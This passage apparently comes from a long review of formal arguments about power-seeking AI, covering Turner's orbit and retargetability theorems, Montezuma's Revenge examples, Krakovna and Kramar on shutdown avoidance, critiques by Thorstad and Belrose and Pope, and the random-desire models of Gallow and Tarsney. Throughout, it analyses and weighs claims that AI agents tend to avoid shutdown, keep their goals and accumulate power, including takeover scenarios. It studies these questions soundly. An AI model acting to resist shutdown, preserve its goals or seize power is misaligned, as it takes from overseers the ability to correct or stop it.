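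To get a probability out of the vote, we have to say how likely each member is. Let w be the probability that death has the wider range, and let the cherry and the apple share the rest equally. Then

P(death is best) = 2w/3 + (1 − w)/6 = 1/6 + w/2.

If the three members are equally likely, this is 1/3, the same as for IID rewards. It exceeds 1/2 when w exceeds 2/3. The theorem holds for every value of w because w does not appear in it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the voting analogy gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

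Two comparisons that each hold for most versions of a prior also may not hold together for most versions. In the example with two rooms and a terminal state, the terminal state has less POWER than the left-hand room under most versions, and the left-hand room has less than the right-hand one under most versions. Turner and colleagues point out that the two majorities may consist of different members. If each were 60% of the orbit, they might share only 20% of it, and the whole ranking would hold only for that 20%.

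### When the orbit has one member

Turner and colleagues show that, for at least half the members of any orbit, the winning side is at least as likely as the other. Their Lemma B.3 applies this to an orbit with a single member, where the result must hold for that member. An IID prior has such an orbit, which is why the theorem's claim about going right at the fork reduced to an inequality between two probabilities. With continuous rewards on states, these are P(right | URS) and P(left | URS).

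The proof only requires the orbit to have one member. The rewards need not be independent, so the proof also covers the sparse prior that rewards one state chosen uniformly at random. Under that prior, a reward in one state rules out a reward anywhere else, but swapping two states leaves the prior unchanged. However, the lemma compares optimality probabilities, which count ties in full for both sides. As we saw with the fork, a sparse prior can produce many ties, and the URS probabilities then depend on how we break them.

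A description-length prior has a large orbit, and so does any prior informed by some knowledge of the designers' intentions. Turner and colleagues stress that their results apply even when we know the reward function for certain. This is correct, but the known reward function may be an exception to the majority in its orbit, as a reward known to be in L was at the fork.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli ask which features of an optimal agent the vote really needs. They write p(X | θ) for the probability that a system brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter might be a utility function, a reward function for training or a number on a dial. The system is retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

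if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

For a utility maximiser in the Pac-Man example, A is death, B is the two fruits, and φ swaps the utilities of death and the cherry. Whenever death is the best ending, the swap makes the cherry best.

A stronger version requires n permutations. For every orbit, Turner and Tadepalli impose three conditions on them:

- Each permutation turns any parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
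- The resulting parameters are all ones that the system accepts.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Their Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The proof counts orbit members. If k members favour A, the first permutation turns them into k members that favour B, the second into k others, and so on, giving at least nk that favour B. In the Pac-Man orbit k is 2, and we can swap death with either fruit, so at least four members favour fruit. The theorem confirms a conjecture from the earlier work that if going right leads to 500 times as many options, it will be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

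Some unexpected systems count as retargetable. Suppose a system reads a number from 1 to 6 and lets the player die only if the number is 1. It has no utilities, but it is retargetable five to one because we can swap 1 with each of the other five numbers. A system that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because no parameter changes its choice. A system that ignores its parameter and picks an ending at random is retargetable, because it never favours death and so there is no preference to reverse. The same reasoning applies to a system that always eats the cherry. The definition only requires that we can reverse any preference for A, not that we can point the system at any goal, as the name suggests.

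### The procedures that qualify

Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-to-1 result for seven ways of choosing among outcomes. Two are forms of optimal choice that differ only in how they treat ties. The others are choosing the worst outcome, softmax (which they call Boltzmann rationality), taking the best of k random draws, satisficing and quantilising. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, and a quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction. More generally, the result covers every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. In each case B must contain n copies of A, and the swaps that show this must leave the full set of options unchanged, so the environment still needs the kind of symmetry that Proposition 6.9 required.

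The next table applies several of these rules to the Pac-Man orbit, with random choice for comparison. Each utility for death occurs in two of the orbit's six members.

| Rule | P(death), utility 10 | P(death), utility 5 | P(death), utility 0 | Votes for fruit and for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 to 2 |
| Worst ending | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 to 2 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 4 to 2 |
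| Best of two random draws | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 4 to 2 |
| Random choice from the top half | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 4 to 2 |
| Random choice among utilities of at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 to 0 |
| Random choice | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 6 to 0 |

The satisficer row differs slightly from the paper's description. According to the paper, two-thirds of the members strictly favour fruit under each of the four rules it illustrates, but under the satisficer only a third do, and the rest tie. The theorem still holds because no member favours death.

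In every row, the three probabilities of death average exactly 1/3. These rules distinguish the endings only by their utilities, so if all six members are equally likely, the three endings are too. The agent that maximises utility dies as often as the one that minimises it and the one that picks at random. The tendency to survive comes entirely from there being two fruits and one death, not from optimisation. Seeing the player survive is therefore no evidence about which of these rules it followed.

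Here the player chooses an ending at random and then reaches it competently, rather than pressing random buttons. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A player who pressed random buttons may well die far more than a third of the time. Compared with that baseline, survival would be evidence of competence, though not of any particular goal.

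### Montezuma's Revenge, step by step

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari adventure game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. It is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The player starts on a platform in the first room and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Up does nothing at the start, and down leads to a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to the game in stages, starting with the first move.

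Set A contains only "down", and B contains the other four actions. If the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, we can swap the reward for "down" with the reward for any action in B, so the agent is retargetable four to one. With IID rewards, it goes down with probability 1/5. The same four-to-one result holds for a simple learner that tries actions over a fixed number of trials, sometimes exploring at random, and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward.

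Suppose that every action except "down" leads to death. The result about first moves still predicts that the agent tends not to go down. But if rewards belong to later outcomes instead of actions, most reward functions favour staying alive, so the agent tends to go down. Each prediction is correct for its own set of permutations. If there are four death screens and thousands of other endings, the probability of going down rises from 1/5 to nearly 1 when we assign rewards to outcomes instead of actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions both less worrying and less useful than retargetability over outcomes.

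Turner and Tadepalli next base the reward on the image on the screen at step 1,000. Images that can occur only if the player has left the first room far outnumber the rest, because they include other rooms and many more combinations of points and items. If there are n times as many (rounding down), an agent that maximises the final reward is retargetable n to one from staying to leaving. Turner and Tadepalli don't estimate n. If it were 1,000 and the rewards were IID, the agent would stay in the first room about 0.1% of the time.

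This large ratio depends on giving every image its own reward, so that a different score in the corner of the screen counts as a different ending. A more realistic reward adds up fixed values for the items the player holds at the end, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. This reward function has only four parameters, and its orbit consists of their permutations. Suppose there is one item of each kind, only the key is in the first room, and the agent can collect any combination. If the four values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the agent stays in the first room only when the other three items all have negative values, which has probability 1/8. The agent still tends to leave, but the tendency is about a hundred times weaker than with separate rewards for a thousand times as many images.

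Turner and Tadepalli allow only positive values, and their result needs a restriction like this. If all four values are negative, the agent prefers to finish with nothing, so no permutation of them will make it leave.

The last stage replaces the perfect planner with reinforcement learning, and the result depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room. No choice of item values changes this, because a reward the agent never encounters can't affect what it learns. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room.

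A better algorithm might also explore the next three rooms. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key, and one that leaves can also finish with a sword or with both items. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if this algorithm trains an agent to stay, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make the agent leave. The swap is needed only if the algorithm overlooks the option of finishing with both items. Both together are worth more than the key alone whenever both values are positive, so an agent that fully optimised its reward would leave under every such reward function.

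Go-Explore, which solved the game, explores well enough to find most of the options. Suppose the only reward is for being in the starting state. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If we move that reward to the end of the game, most algorithms fail, but one that explored thoroughly would learn to finish. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since part of what makes an algorithm impressive is that it can succeed at new tasks. They expect the same of real-world agents, and today's may be harmless only because they can't learn complicated plans.

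This is plausible as far as exploration goes, but if an algorithm reliably learns whatever its reward specifies, designers can also direct it towards harmless outcomes. Its retargetability determines what share of the reward functions in an orbit lead to each kind of outcome, but the actual outcome depends on which of those reward functions the designers choose.

### What a policy's URS probability measures

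A policy's URS probability measures something close to the opposite of its retargetability, although Xu and Rivera's discussion suggests that it might measure retargetability itself. They write that a goal-directed policy should be good at many reward functions, which they take as a sign that it generalises across tasks. They also cite Turner and Tadepalli's paper for the related idea that goal-directed models adapt to unfamiliar settings.

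Turner and Tadepalli state that retargetability is a property of the training process, which turns a reward function into a policy. Power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. A policy in an MDP gives one action for each state and doesn't take a reward function as input. If we draw a policy and then replace its reward function with an independent draw, the probability that the policy is still optimal equals its URS probability (ignoring ties), so a new reward is less likely to change a policy with a higher URS probability. In the two rooms with rewards on transitions and γ = 0.9, the URS probability is 0.340 for "settle in A" and 0.029 for "stay put".

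The probability that two independently drawn reward functions lead to the same policy is the sum of the squared URS probabilities, which is 0.317 in this example. It would be 0.25 if all four policies were equally likely. As in the ten-state experiments, this sum is proportional to the average coherence ratio of policies drawn by URS, so in a given environment, a new reward function changes the optimiser's policy less often when that average is higher.

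A policy can respond to instructions if they are part of the state. Suppose a permanent sign in the two rooms reads either "A" or "B", so that there are four states, each with its own IID reward. For each sign, the agent settles in the better room. Four policies are possible under URS, each with probability 1/4: obeying the sign, doing the opposite, always going to A and always going to B. Since there are 16 deterministic policies, all four have a coherence ratio of 4, so the ratio doesn't distinguish the policy that follows instructions from the ones that ignore them.

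To test for retargetability, we need access to the training process so that we can change the reward, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. A system that always produces "settle in A" would fail this test, even though each of its policies scores as highly as one from a perfect optimiser that happened to produce "settle in A".

### Goals that fit the training rewards

The orbit contains every permutation of the rewards, including many that training would rule out. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider only the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

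The fork shows how such a result can arise. Suppose we train a patient agent only from the hub onwards, so that training fixes the rewards of A, B and C, the highest of which is r. After training, the agent chooses for the first time between the hub and L, which now represents shutdown. Training did not constrain the agent's reward for L, so suppose it is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent then shuts down with probability 1 − r, which is 0.1 if r is 0.9 but 0.8 if r is 0.2. Training on the other endings can therefore make shutdown unlikely or likely, depending on how the best of their rewards compares with the rewards L might have.

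Now let the hub also lead to two endings, D and E, that the agent never saw in training. The probability of shutdown becomes (1 − r³)/3, or 0.09 for r = 0.9 and 0.33 for r = 0.2. It can't exceed 1/3, whatever happened in training, because we can still swap L's reward with D's or E's without contradicting any training reward. The orbit argument still works, but only for unseen states. The second of Turner and Tadepalli's three conditions already allows for this, since it only requires that the swapped parameters be permitted.

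The argument then depends on whether training leaves open the agent's goals in unseen states. If the network generalises from what it has seen, its reward for L may depend heavily on its rewards for similar states. For example, shutdown might resemble the end of a training episode. The swaps would then produce goals that fit the training rewards but that the network is very unlikely to learn.

A trained network also may not have a reward function as its goal. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that capable algorithms don't necessarily train networks that are best understood as optimising their reward. The reward provides gradients that change the network, but this doesn't ensure that the network pursues reward in situations unlike its training. The retargetability theorem doesn't need to assume that the network pursues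 reward, because it depends only on how the trained behaviour varies with the reward. Applying the theorem requires showing how that behaviour varies, and for agents in the real world Turner and Tadepalli offer what they call speculation. They guess that training may give an agent internal goals, and that different rewards would produce different ones.

In his thesis, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction counts every possible objective, including those no designer would write down. He also puts the probability that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but adds that the thesis doesn't set out the full case for that number. He is more careful in the paper with his colleagues from the same period, where they warn that the results "do not mathematically *prove*"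 that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad asks what the theorems would have to establish to support an argument for human extinction or permanent loss of control. He separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would be useful for achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will actually pursue power. The third is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

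The argument needs the third claim, but Thorstad objects that the theorems show only that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. This would matter once an agent was trying to take control, since people might then want to switch it off, but it doesn't show that the agent would try. The formal definition of power doesn't show this either, because an agent has high POWER if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to help humanity or save the whales. Thorstad also mentions an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that removing people from power could itself foreclose options.

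Turner and colleagues agree with much of this. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Their models contain a single agent, so a theorem about those models could hardly settle the question. The results that remain are still relevant to safety, because shutdown is a safeguard against many kinds of fault. Thorstad accepts that resistance to shutdown is an important part of the larger argument.

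His objection to the voting itself goes deeper. He considers the environment with two rooms and a terminal state, and an agent with these values:

| State | Value |
|---|---|
| Terminal state (shutdown) | 3 |
| Start | 0 |
| Left room: entrance, and the two further states | 0, 2, 2 |
| Right room: entrance, and the two further states | 0, 1, 1 |

This agent shuts itself down. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly best in 321 (19%) of the 1,680 possible arrangements of the eight values. Thorstad calls the other permutations of the agent's values "motivationally inert", since the agent acts only on the values it has.

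He thinks the most natural way to make the permutations relevant is to say the agent was lucky, because it could easily have ended up with one of the others. To test this, he imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he finds it implausible that he could easily have had them swapped. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 produces 24 permutations, 18 of which favour a crime, but his chance of becoming a criminal hardly changes.

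The retargetability theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it replaces the optimal agent with a wider class of systems but still counts the members of an orbit equally. The better reply is that some permutations may be real possibilities for an AI even if they aren't for Thorstad. Turner and colleagues argue that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. They concede that we do have other information, since designers try to specify good rewards, but add that avoiding the bad members of the orbit may still be hard. In the Pac-Man formula, the two sides disagree about how close w is to 1, though both accept that it isn't 1/3.

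Thorstad is optimistic because he thinks capable systems learn what people value. The known cases of badly learned goals mostly involve simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests. As an informal test, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

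This is good evidence that the model knows what people would object to. In reply to a similar argument, Turner had already written in his thesis that an AI might know exactly what we wanted and still not do it, because knowledge affects its behaviour only if its objective gives it a reason to act on that knowledge. One conversation about a hypothetical case can't show whether GPT-4o would act on what it knows. But Turner's reply shows only that a system could know our values without sharing them. It doesn't estimate how often training produces such a system, and we can't get that estimate from the orbit.

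### What the count is over

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to counting arguments more generally in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly dispute the argument that trained AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because so many goals would lead to scheming. They point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Yet networks often do generalise.

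Counting functions is a poor way to predict what training will produce. Suppose a task has 1,024 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a network is trained on 924 of them and tested on the other 100. There are 2¹⁰⁰ functions that match all the training answers, but only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of them pass the test by getting at least 90 answers right. If training picked one of these functions uniformly at random, we would almost certainly never see a network pass. Networks do pass such tests when the task has a pattern, because training is far more likely to produce some functions than others.

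This is a strong objection to drawing a trained agent's goal uniformly from those that fit its training, as the calculation with L, D and E did. It applies less directly to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which counts the reward functions we might feed into training. The biases of the training process are already part of p(X | θ), so they affect whether the theorem's conditions hold but not whether the theorem is true.

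Even a small fixed bias can break those conditions. Suppose that training produces an agent that dies unless some fruit is worth at least 4 more than death, perhaps because death is so much easier to find. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the agent still chooses fruit under four of the six members. If fruit has to be worth at least 6 more, the agent dies under four of them. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, even the smaller bias makes the agent die under all six. Retargetability has to hold for every permitted parameter, so this process isn't retargetable unless we exclude utilities that are close together.

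A bias towards fruit would instead make the majority larger. DQN's failure to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case of a bias towards the easy outcome, and Go-Explore largely removes that bias. For a large network trained on many tasks, we would need experiments to find out which outcomes training is biased towards and how much reward it takes to overcome that bias.

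## Decision problems with randomly drawn desires

Philosophers have studied the same procedure without assuming an MDP. Their usual starting point is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal: staying alive, keeping its goals, improving its own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom infers that a superintelligent AI would probably pursue them, and sees here the outlines of an argument that creating one leads to existential catastrophe by default. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), tests this inference by drawing an agent's desires at random and asking what it would then be rational to do. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

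Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the claim that these things would be valuable to have from the claim that agents will pursue them. He tests the second claim because only it predicts behaviour. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses the same distinction and argues that the strength of both claims depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have.

### Desires about whole histories

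In Gallow's model, the agent assigns a number D(W) to every "world" W, a complete history from the beginning of time to the end. An action A gives each world a probability P_A(W), and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, the sum over W of D(W) × P_A(W). The model has no discount rate, and no reward accumulates along the way. The agent can prefer a world in which it never existed.

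Gallow calls desires "sampled randomly" if they meet four conditions:

- Each D(W) has a continuous distribution.
- All the distributions have the same mean, μ.
- Each distribution is symmetric about μ.
- The desires for different worlds are independent.

If the distributions are also normal with equal variance, he calls the desires "sampled normally". This is an IID prior on histories instead of on states or transitions.

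Gallow proves that, when desires are sampled at random, each of two actions is equally likely to be the better one. We can see why by reflecting each desire about μ, replacing every D(W) with 2μ − D(W). The new desires are exactly as likely as the old ones, and they reverse every comparison between actions. This argument requires symmetric distributions but, unlike the swapping argument for the fork, no symmetry in the environment.

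### A lottery that is never the best choice

Suppose the agent can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a lottery that gives each with probability 1/2. The lottery's value is the average of D(A) and D(B), which can't exceed the larger of the two. So the lottery is never strictly best, for the same reason that a randomising policy was never strictly best in the single decision.

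The lottery still has an even chance of beating each of the other options separately. It beats A whenever the agent prefers B to A, which happens half the time, but in those cases B beats the lottery. So an option can win half of its pairwise comparisons and never come first. Gallow gives a general version in which each world has an act that is certain to lead to it, and one further act might lead to any of them.

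The example assumes that the agent doesn't care how it gets A. Gallow calls this a small-world decision, because the description of an outcome leaves out which action led to it. In a grand-world decision the description includes the action, so no two actions can lead to the same outcome. Winning A in a lottery then differs from choosing A, and an agent might enjoy the surprise of winning. The log of past actions at the fork had the same effect. Gallow thinks real decisions are grand-world ones, and he shows that in such decisions every available action is uniquely best for infinitely many desires.

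### How much certainty helps

Suppose, then, that the lottery's outcomes differ from those available for certain. If the desires are normal with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an action has standard deviation

σ × √(the sum over W of P_A(W)²).

The standard deviation of an action's value is σ if its outcome is certain and σ/√k if it is a lottery over k equally likely outcomes, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel. As with short and long loops, actions whose values vary more are more likely to rank first, and also to rank last. Gallow proves that an action becomes more likely to be best as it leaves less to chance, and gives an example with three actions whose probabilities of being best are 38%, 33% and 29%.

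| Outcomes in the lottery | P(lottery is best) against two certain outcomes | P(lottery is best) against nine certain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uncertainty) | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.009 |
| Unlimited | 0.250 | 0.002 |

Replacing an action's certain outcome with a coin toss between two outcomes makes the action slightly less likely to be best when it has two rivals, and about half as likely when it has nine. The last row shows Gallow's lower limit, which is that each of n actions is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. A lottery over very many outcomes is always worth about μ, so it is best only if every rival is worth less than μ, and each rival has a one-half probability of that.

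The bias depends on the symmetry condition. Suppose instead that each outcome is worth 10ʲ, with j drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,000, so that the values nearly always differ by orders of magnitude. A 50/50 lottery over C and D then beats both A and B whenever C or D has the largest value of the four, which has probability 1/2. The lottery is therefore twice as likely to be best as either certain outcome. If the values are penalties of −10ʲ, the lottery wins only when C and D both have smaller penalties than A and B, which has probability 1/6. Both priors are IID, but agents tend to choose lotteries under the first and avoid them under the second.

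### Keeping later choices

Gallow's second bias resembles the result for the fork. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The agent has ten plans, each of which leads to one history for certain, so each is best with probability 1/10. Only one plan takes the first prize, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 0.9.

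Gallow derives this for two theories of rational choice over time. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicting what it will choose later and taking that as given. The two theories agree in the prize game, but they can disagree when somebody has predicted the agent's choices and rewarded it in advance, as in Gallow's example of an agent that gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction.

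A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with playing, so Gallow concludes that a resolute agent is much more likely to play than to stay safe.

That conclusion treats all plans as equally likely, but the plans with more rounds also leave more to chance. Suppose every way the game can end, including each death, has an independent, normally distributed value. The agent plays the first round with probability 0.5 if there is only one round and 0.64 if there are two. As we add more rounds, the probability levels off at about three-quarters. (Gallow says that a sophisticated agent would stay safe more often than a resolute one, but with fixed desires and no predictions, both make the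 same first move.) So the agent still usually plays, but less often than counting plans suggests.

### Keeping the same desires

Gallow also finds a bias towards desire preservation, the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's model supports. Suppose an agent will choose between prizes a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it cares only about which prize it gets, keeping its desires is never worse than changing them. It will keep them if it prefers b and be indifferent if it prefers a.

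In the grand-world version, the agent may also care about the change itself. It compares one history, in which its desires change and it takes prize a, with the better of two histories in which it keeps its desires. Gallow says only that the probability of keeping its desires exceeds 50%. If the desires are IID, the probability is 2/3, because the three histories are equally likely to be the best and two of them involve no change. If the agent can't tell which prize its changed self would take and gives each a probability of 1/2, changing becomes a lottery and the probability of keeping its desires rises to 0.70.

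The bias against changing desires arises because an agent with new desires would no longer choose the prize it now prefers. In other decisions, an agent best satisfies its present desires by changing them. One of Gallow's agents wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Each press makes it want to press the other button instead, but its present goal still requires it to press the left one now.

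Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation can't settle that dispute, because he assumes the agent judges its future self's choices by its present desires. An AI might also keep its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality, for example because it values them.

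### What Gallow does not find

Gallow finds no general bias towards the other four items on Bostrom's list: survival, cognitive improvement, technology and resources. Pursuing some of them may even leave more to chance. An agent that makes itself more intelligent can't be sure what it will then decide, and a world with a new, disruptive agent may be less predictable than one without it. Gallow also doubts that the biases he does find favour exterminating humanity, because people's resistance would be hard to predict and a world without other agents might present fewer choices.

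A commenter on Gallow's draft proposed a million-step environment where an agent can spend early steps on technology, resources and better thinking. The commenter expected most agents with random desires to do this. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases here. If gaining power leads to more choices, more plans begin with it, which makes it more likely, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

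The commenter then objected that Gallow's result about even odds compares one complete plan with another, whereas Bostrom's claim concerns first steps that many plans share. Every plan that starts by improving technology could have an even chance of beating every plan that doesn't, even though the best plan nearly always starts that way. This happens in Gallow's prize game, where each plan that waits beats taking the first prize only half the time, but the agent waits nine times in ten.

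The commenter also proposed removing both biases by making the environment deterministic and keeping the number of later actions fixed. In a small example, an agent starts at 0 on a number line and makes ten moves of 0.01, up or down. Instead of making its first move, it can buy an upgrade that makes the other nine moves 0.1 each. Each of these three first choices leads to 2⁹ possible histories. If the agent's desires over histories are IID, it upgrades with probability 1/3, so there is no bias. But if it only wants the final number to be as high as possible, or as low as possible, it always upgrades, because it can then reach 0.9 or −0.9 instead of 0.1 or −0.1.

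The case for technology therefore depends on similar histories having similar values, as they do for an agent that wants a high number. Other commenters criticised Gallow's independence condition for ruling this out. At the fork, making A, B and C alike weakened the preference for the side with more endings, but on the number line similarity creates a preference. An agent that wants to finish at exactly 0.04 still shouldn't buy the upgrade, because the upgrade would prevent it from stopping there.

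Gallow answers such criticism by saying that he chose the distribution he considered most natural for somebody who knows nothing about the agent's desires. He reasonably asks anyone who rejects it to say which distribution makes the convergence thesis true. One commenter thought the only non-arbitrary choice was the distribution that actual training produces. The thesis would then have to be tested by experiment, which is close to Gallow's own conclusion.

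### Three strengths of convergence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, aims to identify what is true in the claim that agents seek power. Its agents move through a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on their choices and others on chance, and they care only about the final outcome. Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about the prior over utilities. The prior must stay the same when utilities are swapped between outcomes, give every region of possible utilities positive probability, and give zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally. The utilities needn't be independent or symmetric about their mean.

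He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for an agent choosing between two positions in a tree, one ranked above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1. Each must hold for every prior that meets his conditions, and the agent breaks ties at random.

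Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over final outcomes. From each position, the agent can obtain a set of lotteries, including by randomising. He compares these sets in four ways.

| Position 1 has more power than position 2 if ... | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| its set contains all of position 2's lotteries and others besides | Strict |
| position 2's lotteries all lie in the interior of its set | Absolute |
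| its set contains position 2's lotteries, and others, after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| position 2's lotteries all lie in the interior of its set after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

The second row gives the strongest result. Suppose an agent faces a lottery over three outcomes, each with probability 1/3. An upgrade would let it move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes wants the upgrade, because it can move that point from its worst outcome to its best. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 would accept a nearly 2% chance of the worst outcome to get the upgrade.

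Relabelling weakens the result because the agent's actual outcomes may matter more than how many lotteries it can choose from. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names of the first two outcomes turns the up lottery into the first of the down lotteries, so going down leads to more power. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so the odds of going up or down are even.

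Gallow had warned that some definitions make it trivial that power is valuable. He says that if power means being able to pursue one's goals without giving anything up, it is valuable only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but points out that his definitions don't mention the agent's goals, and that the results imply that agents will sometimes make sacrifices or take risks for power. He also uses the results to defend part of Bostrom's list. A living agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, so survival gives an agent every lottery that death does. Free information never removes a lottery either, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

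Gallow would distinguish some outcomes that Tarsney's model treats as the same. Suppose death leads to outcome X, a surviving agent can choose X, Y or Z, and utilities are IID. In Tarsney's model, the agent chooses survival if it prefers Y or Z and tosses a coin if it prefers X, so it survives with probability 5/6. If dying with X and surviving with X count as different outcomes, there are four outcomes and the probability is 3/4. Both models favour survival, but only Tarsney's guarantees that survival is never worse than death.

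### When power gives no ranking

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent if it must predict a strict preference wherever it ranks one position above another. With four outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second.

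Which position is more popular therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, which Tarsney's conditions do not determine. The second position is better exactly when the agent's highest and lowest utilities add up to more than the two in between. Under Gallow's symmetry and independence conditions this happens half the time, so his prior favours neither position. The same difference between agents also determined whether they liked lotteries with jackpots and disasters.

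Absolute power avoids this problem. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can also bring about any lottery, so no other position offers it anything it lacks. Tarsney adds that a slight change in the available lotteries changes preferences only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore thinks convergence predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of dominating everyone else. In a world where many agents keep each other in check, gaining power usually means giving something up, so his rankings often don't apply.

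His definition doesn't imply that one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one person's control limits the others'.

### From a tendency to one agent

If we already know an agent's desires, we can't predict its choice any better by learning which option is more likely to be optimal under randomly drawn desires. An agent that wants only the first prize takes it on the first day, even though nine in ten agents wait. Thorstad made the same point about permutations.

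If we don't know the desires, the probability is useful only as far as we trust the prior. Its size also matters, because Gallow counts any probability above 1/N for one of N actions as a bias, and such a bias can be small. In his example, people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either. Raising the probability of one of a hundred actions from 1% to 2% is also a bias, though the agent still does something else 98% of the time.

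Tarsney's weak and strict results have the same limitation, since a strict result could cover only 50.1% of agents. But absolute convergence covers almost every agent that the prior allows, so we can predict a choice without knowing the goal. This result assumes, however, that agents care only about final outcomes. Tarsney notes that an agent might dislike the act of seeking power, whatever its outcome, and thinks this would rule out absolute convergence but perhaps not the weaker kinds.

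Even a slight concern for the act itself makes a large difference when the gain in power is small. We can extend the earlier one-point upgrade example, where the utilities of the three outcomes are independent and normally distributed, by adding a random liking for accepting the upgrade and another for declining it.

| Standard deviation of the liking for each act, relative to that of the outcomes | P(agent accepts the upgrade) |
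|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |

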